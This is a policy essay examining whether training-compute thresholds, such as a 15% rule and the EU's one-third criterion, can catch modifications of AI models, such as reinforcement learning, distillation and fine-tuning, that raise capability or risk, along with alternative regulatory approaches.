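A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 50% brings a large gain when the model gets one attempt, but a small gain when it gets 256. If the trained model still does far better than its base model when both get many attempts, it has probably learned something new.

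Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested several Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, among others, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

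Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly. Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 still scored well above its base model as the number of attempts, k, grew, so it had apparently learned something from R1.

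*ProRL* (2025), a reply from researchers at Nvidia, argued that longer reinforcement learning can find solutions that the base model misses even with extensive sampling. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. Chen and colleagues found that the model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

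They then shifted training towards problems that the model rarely solved. Pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On three other tests, it stayed within half a point of the base model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a larger effect. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But in each of three rounds they first trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve, so their method is partly distillation. They think the examples were necessary because a model that fails every attempt at a problem gets no signal to learn from.

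Evidence from models' internals is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model produced, but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that training sharpens what the base model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limits of its ability. That seems about right, though Chen and Cai's experiments used models of only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

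For a regulator, elicitation can be nearly as serious as a new ability. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if one answer in 256 is right, but a user has to know which one. A program can check a maths answer or a piece of code, but nobody can easily check 256 proposed laboratory procedures, so raising the chance that a single procedure is right from 1% to 50% makes a useless model usable. The effect is larger on long tasks. In a 20-step task, raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 99% raises the completion rate from about 1% to 82%.

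If nobody had elicited the ability before, safety tests on the base model will also have missed it. Goemans and colleagues call this elicitation failure and expect developers to find it increasingly hard to anticipate what others will do with their models. Heim and Koessler's partial remedy is to fine-tune the base model during testing to see what it could become. This works only if somebody tests the base model, and these rules don't require that for models below the threshold. It also works poorly for abilities that a model later acquires from a stronger one.

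### Narrow gains in dangerous fields

Davidson and colleagues describe two ways an enhancement could be dangerous. It could make a model more capable in general, including at illicit tasks, or it could improve the model in one dangerous field. Their example of the second is connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. Such a gain might barely raise the model's average score across many tests, and it would not make the model comparable to the most advanced ones. But it could matter more than a broad improvement if the missing skill was what kept someone from making a weapon.

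Compute is an especially poor guide to risk in biology. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more for them. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools. Hooker notes that one biological model exceeded the executive order's 10²³ threshold sixfold without appearing to be much riskier than earlier ones.

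There is not enough evidence of dangerous narrow gains from training that uses little compute to support premise 2. The measured gains are mostly in mathematics, programming and science questions. Goemans and colleagues describe a more relevant case, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown security flaw. But that gain came from the software around the model, not from further training. They also cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. This overstates the survey's result for data alone, because its estimate of Minerva's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) reached the thousands only when the model also took a vote among many answers.

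Reasoning training depends on answers that are easy to check, so gains from little compute seem more likely in hacking, where an attack visibly works or fails, than in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory. Premise 2 is plausible for hacking but largely untested for biology.

### Capability and risk

Risk can also change while capability stays the same. Hooker compares two models trained with the same number of FLOP, only one of which has had safety training. Both fall on the same side of any compute threshold, although one is much less risky. Light fine-tuning can increase risk by weakening a model's safeguards without making it any more capable. The extra compute is negligible and the CEG is about 1, so neither a compute figure nor a capability test would reveal the change.

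This is a reason to doubt that compute can identify the derived models that matter, but strictly it isn't evidence for premise 2, which is about added capability. It applies equally to Hooker's index unless the index also measures how well a model's safeguards hold up.

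## Where a modification threshold could be set

Premise 3 is that no workable compute threshold would catch the modifications that matter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) makes the most careful argument for a specific figure. It proposes counting fine-tuning towards a model's total compute only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either in one run or across several combined.

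The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have stopped just below the threshold, then kept training and called it fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would have closed that gap, but some researchers who wrote about the order thought this impractical. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. The researchers wanted a figure that would separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining.

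### Where the 15% comes from

Their derivation uses the results of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training data. It has three steps:

1. Loss (how badly a model predicts text) has a standard deviation of about 1% in those results, so a fall of about 2% is the smallest that one can be 95% sure is real.
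2. Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15.
3. A 2% fall therefore needs compute to grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The smallest detectable change may differ from the smallest one that should worry a regulator, but the derivation has two problems that are more serious.

It assumes that fine-tuning improves a model at the same rate as pre-training. That contradicts premise 1, and both DeepSeek-R1's results and Pistillo and Villalobos's own evidence count against it. To show that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model on narrow tasks, they plot three families of models, all fine-tuned with less than 10% of the base model's compute. Loss is also a poor measure of such gains, because a model can get much better at mathematics without predicting general text any better.

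The other problem is the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Only the other two terms shrink. When a developer balances N and D optimally, the sum of those terms falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154. The 0.15 therefore seems to describe only the reducible part of the loss, but Pistillo and Villalobos apply it to the whole loss.

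The following recalculation is not in either paper. At 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget Hoffmann and colleagues used for their model Chinchilla, the formula's best model has about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.241 and its total loss is 1.931. A 2% fall in the total is 0.039, which is 16% of the reducible part, and so:

(0.202/0.241)^(−1/0.154) ≈ 3.1

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the compute has to triple, whereas in the original derivation it had to grow by only a seventh.

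| Constants | Base compute (FLOP) | Growth in compute for a 2% fall in loss | Fall in loss from 15% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 5.76 × 10²³ | 3.1 times | 0.26% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 5.9 times | 0.18% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 5.76 × 10²³ | 5.1 times | 0.20% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 18 times | 0.12% |

The figures for 10²⁵ FLOP are rough. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates beyond the models used to fit it. All four figures are also somewhat too low for fine-tuning, because they are for a model that grows along with its data. In the mildest case, someone who can only add data would need 3.4 times the compute instead of 3.1 times.

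The two corrections move the threshold in opposite directions. By the paper's own reasoning, a modification threshold should be at least 200% of the original compute, which almost no modification would reach. The measured gains from post-training suggest that it should be far below 15%. The 15% figure may still be a reasonable convention for spotting disguised retraining, but the scaling laws don't support it.

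### The EU's one third

The European Commission explains why it has a threshold but not how it arrived at one third. It expects that a modification this large will significantly change the model and will have used enough data to raise copyright questions. It also considers that, if the base model carried systemic risk, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how that risk would change. These reasons are plausible for a modification of that size, but they would be about as plausible at a fifth or a half. By the formulas above, a third more compute lowers the loss by only 0.2% to 0.5%.

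According to *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026), the consultation draft of the guidelines had a second test, which would have made a modifier a provider if the combined compute of the base model and the modification crossed 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. The July 2025 guidelines kept only the one-third criterion. Under that criterion, someone who adds 20% more compute to a base model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model of 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming its provider, while the original provider's own model stays below 10²⁵ FLOP.

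### Four modifications compared

The table shows how both figures, and a cumulative rule with the EU's threshold, apply to four amounts of further training. The first is roughly the amount used for Toolformer or DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, the second roughly that for R1, and the third roughly that for Minerva. The fourth is a run twice the size of the original, which triples the total.

| Further training (share of base compute) | Above 15%? | Above one third? | Base compute needed for the total to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
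|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No | No | 9.99 × 10²⁴ |
| 5% | No | No | 9.52 × 10²⁴ |
| 10% | No | No | 9.09 × 10²⁴ |
| 200% | Yes | Yes | 3.33 × 10²⁴ |

The modifications that gained the most for their compute fall below both figures. Under the cumulative rule, they would push a model over the threshold only if the base model was already within a tenth of it. The 15% proposal is more lenient than a plain cumulative rule because it does not count fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of the base model's compute. Under a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, a developer could take a model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, add 14% and reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ without legally crossing the threshold.

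The share of compute used in post-training can be uncertain. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts R1's post-training at about 20% of its compute, but DeepSeek's GPU-hours imply 5%. Under a 15% rule, R1's post-training would count only on the higher estimate.

A threshold would have to be about 0.05% of the base model's training compute to cover DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, and much lower to cover s1, which learned to reason from 1,000 examples. Training s1 took about seven GPU-hours, which is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is less than 0.001% of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train its base model, and fine-tuning the same model overnight on one such chip would probably use more. A threshold low enough to cover s1 would therefore cover nearly all fine-tuning,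 including most of the 80,000 Llama derivatives.

Premise 3 therefore looks right for the gains that need the least compute, but it is wrong for large runs, which would exceed either threshold and will matter more as post-training grows.

### Duties on the original developer

Regulators could instead cover more base models, so that someone has examined a model before others modify it. The tenfold safety buffer that Heim and Koessler suggest would do this, but it would also cover more developers. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10²⁴. A tenfold buffer would then have roughly doubled the number of organisations covered, which seems manageable, although both counts have probably grown since.

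Erben and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, would instead raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They are concerned that regulators can examine only so many models thoroughly, so they would concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced and leave out older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but think that society's adaptation to AI and the shortage of evaluators may be reasons to raise it. Their proposal makes sense if the aim is to monitor the most advanced models. But it would make the problem of derived models worse, since the base of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model would be below the threshold by a factor of almost 30.

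A buffer helps only if the original developer also tests the base model with the best known enhancements before release, including fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. This testing is practical because the enhancements take little compute. A developer that used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model could try a dozen modifications, each taking 0.1% of that amount, with only 1.2% more compute.

The main objection is that nobody can test for techniques that don't exist yet. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, considers whether developers could calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no way to do this and doubted that one would appear soon. Testing can show that a model becomes dangerous after a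 particular modification, but not that it is safe after every other. A developer who has published a model's weights also cannot take them back when a better enhancement appears.

### Adjusting the count

Regulators could also keep the compute threshold but adjust it for techniques that save compute. For distilled models, Pistillo and Villalobos would divide it by about ten, giving 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. Alternatively, they would regulate any distilled model whose teacher (the stronger model it learned from) is above the ordinary threshold.

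The lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, but not a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text, which would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher rule would probably have covered neither. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model behind R1, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The factor of ten is a rough summary of very different cases. In the examples that Pistillo and Villalobos collect, one distilled model used 50 times less compute than its teacher, while another was only 40% smaller. Some of the distilled models were less capable than their teachers, so the difference in size overstates the saving. In the one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot at equal performance, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5.

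They argue that few organisations would be affected, but they count those that have trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The new duties would fall on anyone who distils into such models, which a team can do with seven GPU-hours. They concede in a footnote that distillation takes so little compute that the number of developers could grow a lot.

Pistillo and Villalobos's multiplier for inference compute is even harder to apply. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and they would add the equivalent to the model's total. But whoever runs an open model decides how much inference compute it uses, so the same weights could be above the threshold on one computer and below it on another. They doubt that regulators could monitor this for mathematics and programming, where extra inference compute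 can replace even more training and hundreds of models might be within range of the threshold.

### Measuring the change itself

If compute is a poor sign of significant change, a regulator could measure the change directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the original and modified models on four broad cognitive abilities and adding up the differences:

d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's level on ability i and Cₐ,ᵢ is the modified model's. The modified model counts as new if d exceeds some threshold. The sum works well for successive modifications because small changes in the same direction add up to the full distance from the original. That would help with the EU's unsettled question of whether a modifier's successive changes count together.

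This measure suits broad changes, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say it is not meant to detect improvement on a few specific tasks. A model that became much better at one dangerous task and stayed the same elsewhere might score low. The measure also treats losses like gains, so a modification that made the model worse at everything could count as creating a "new" model. The largest increase in any one hazardous field would be a better measure for catching dangerous modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider using the largest single change, but prefer the sum because it adds up across modifications. They also describe comparing the two models' answers question by question, which can focus on a chosen field but depends heavily on the choice of questions.

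They call direct measurement "moderately burdensome", and it would be more burdensome for a hobbyist. They therefore suggest looking for proxies that are easier to measure, such as compute, money or the amount and variety of data. To test a proxy, researchers would apply a common modification method in varying amounts to several models, measure how much each model's abilities changed, and set a threshold only if the proxy predicted the change well. They warn that the results will differ by method, since some kinds of fine-tuning achieve the same change with much less compute.

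The study sets no figure for either approach because it treats the choice as a policy decision. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says its series of expert studies informed the Commission's guidelines. This study says experiments are needed to establish a link between compute and behavioural change, but the guidelines cite none for the one-third threshold.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third criterion and add a judgement about risk. A modifier would become a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original compute, or if a "consequence scan" showed that it created major risks. The scan draws on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, likely and detectable they are. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not, however little compute it took. Unlike the compute figures, this test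 could also catch a modification that removes safeguards without adding capability.

The drawback is that everyone who modifies a model must do a scan, including the many whose changes are harmless. Hacker and Holweg reject a stricter rule, under which every modifier would have to prove by testing that risk had not increased, as too burdensome for small firms. Yet they also stress that a little fine-tuning can make a model misbehave unexpectedly. A scan that covers only the data and the intended use would miss this, and a scan that could detect it would require much of the testing they want to avoid. This approach also relies on modifiers to judge themselves, so it will do little about those who mean harm.

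### Original developers or modifiers

These proposals differ mainly in whom they make responsible. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares the options. Original developers are fewer and better resourced, but they can't foresee every modification, and strict duties may lead them to restrict harmless ones. If their precautions fail, a regulator with no power over modifiers can't intervene directly. Modifiers know what they changed, but they are numerous and may know too little about the base model to assess the result. The third option is voluntary guidance and liability for harm, which keeps the law narrow but may not be enough.

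Williams and colleagues would start with guidance for both original developers and modifiers. They would also want any regulation of original developers to include duties to reduce the risk from later modification. They would add duties for selected modifiers, possibly including testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents, only where those modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order seems sensible, but it leaves a gap when the base model is below the compute threshold, because its developer then has no duty to reduce the risk from later modification. It therefore works best with a safety buffer.

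Much also depends on who controls the weights. The Commission treats this as an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer modified the model, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service. The provider can then inspect the training data, test the modified model and withdraw it. After an open release, only the modifier can do these things before others get the modified model, and the regulator may not know who the modifier is.
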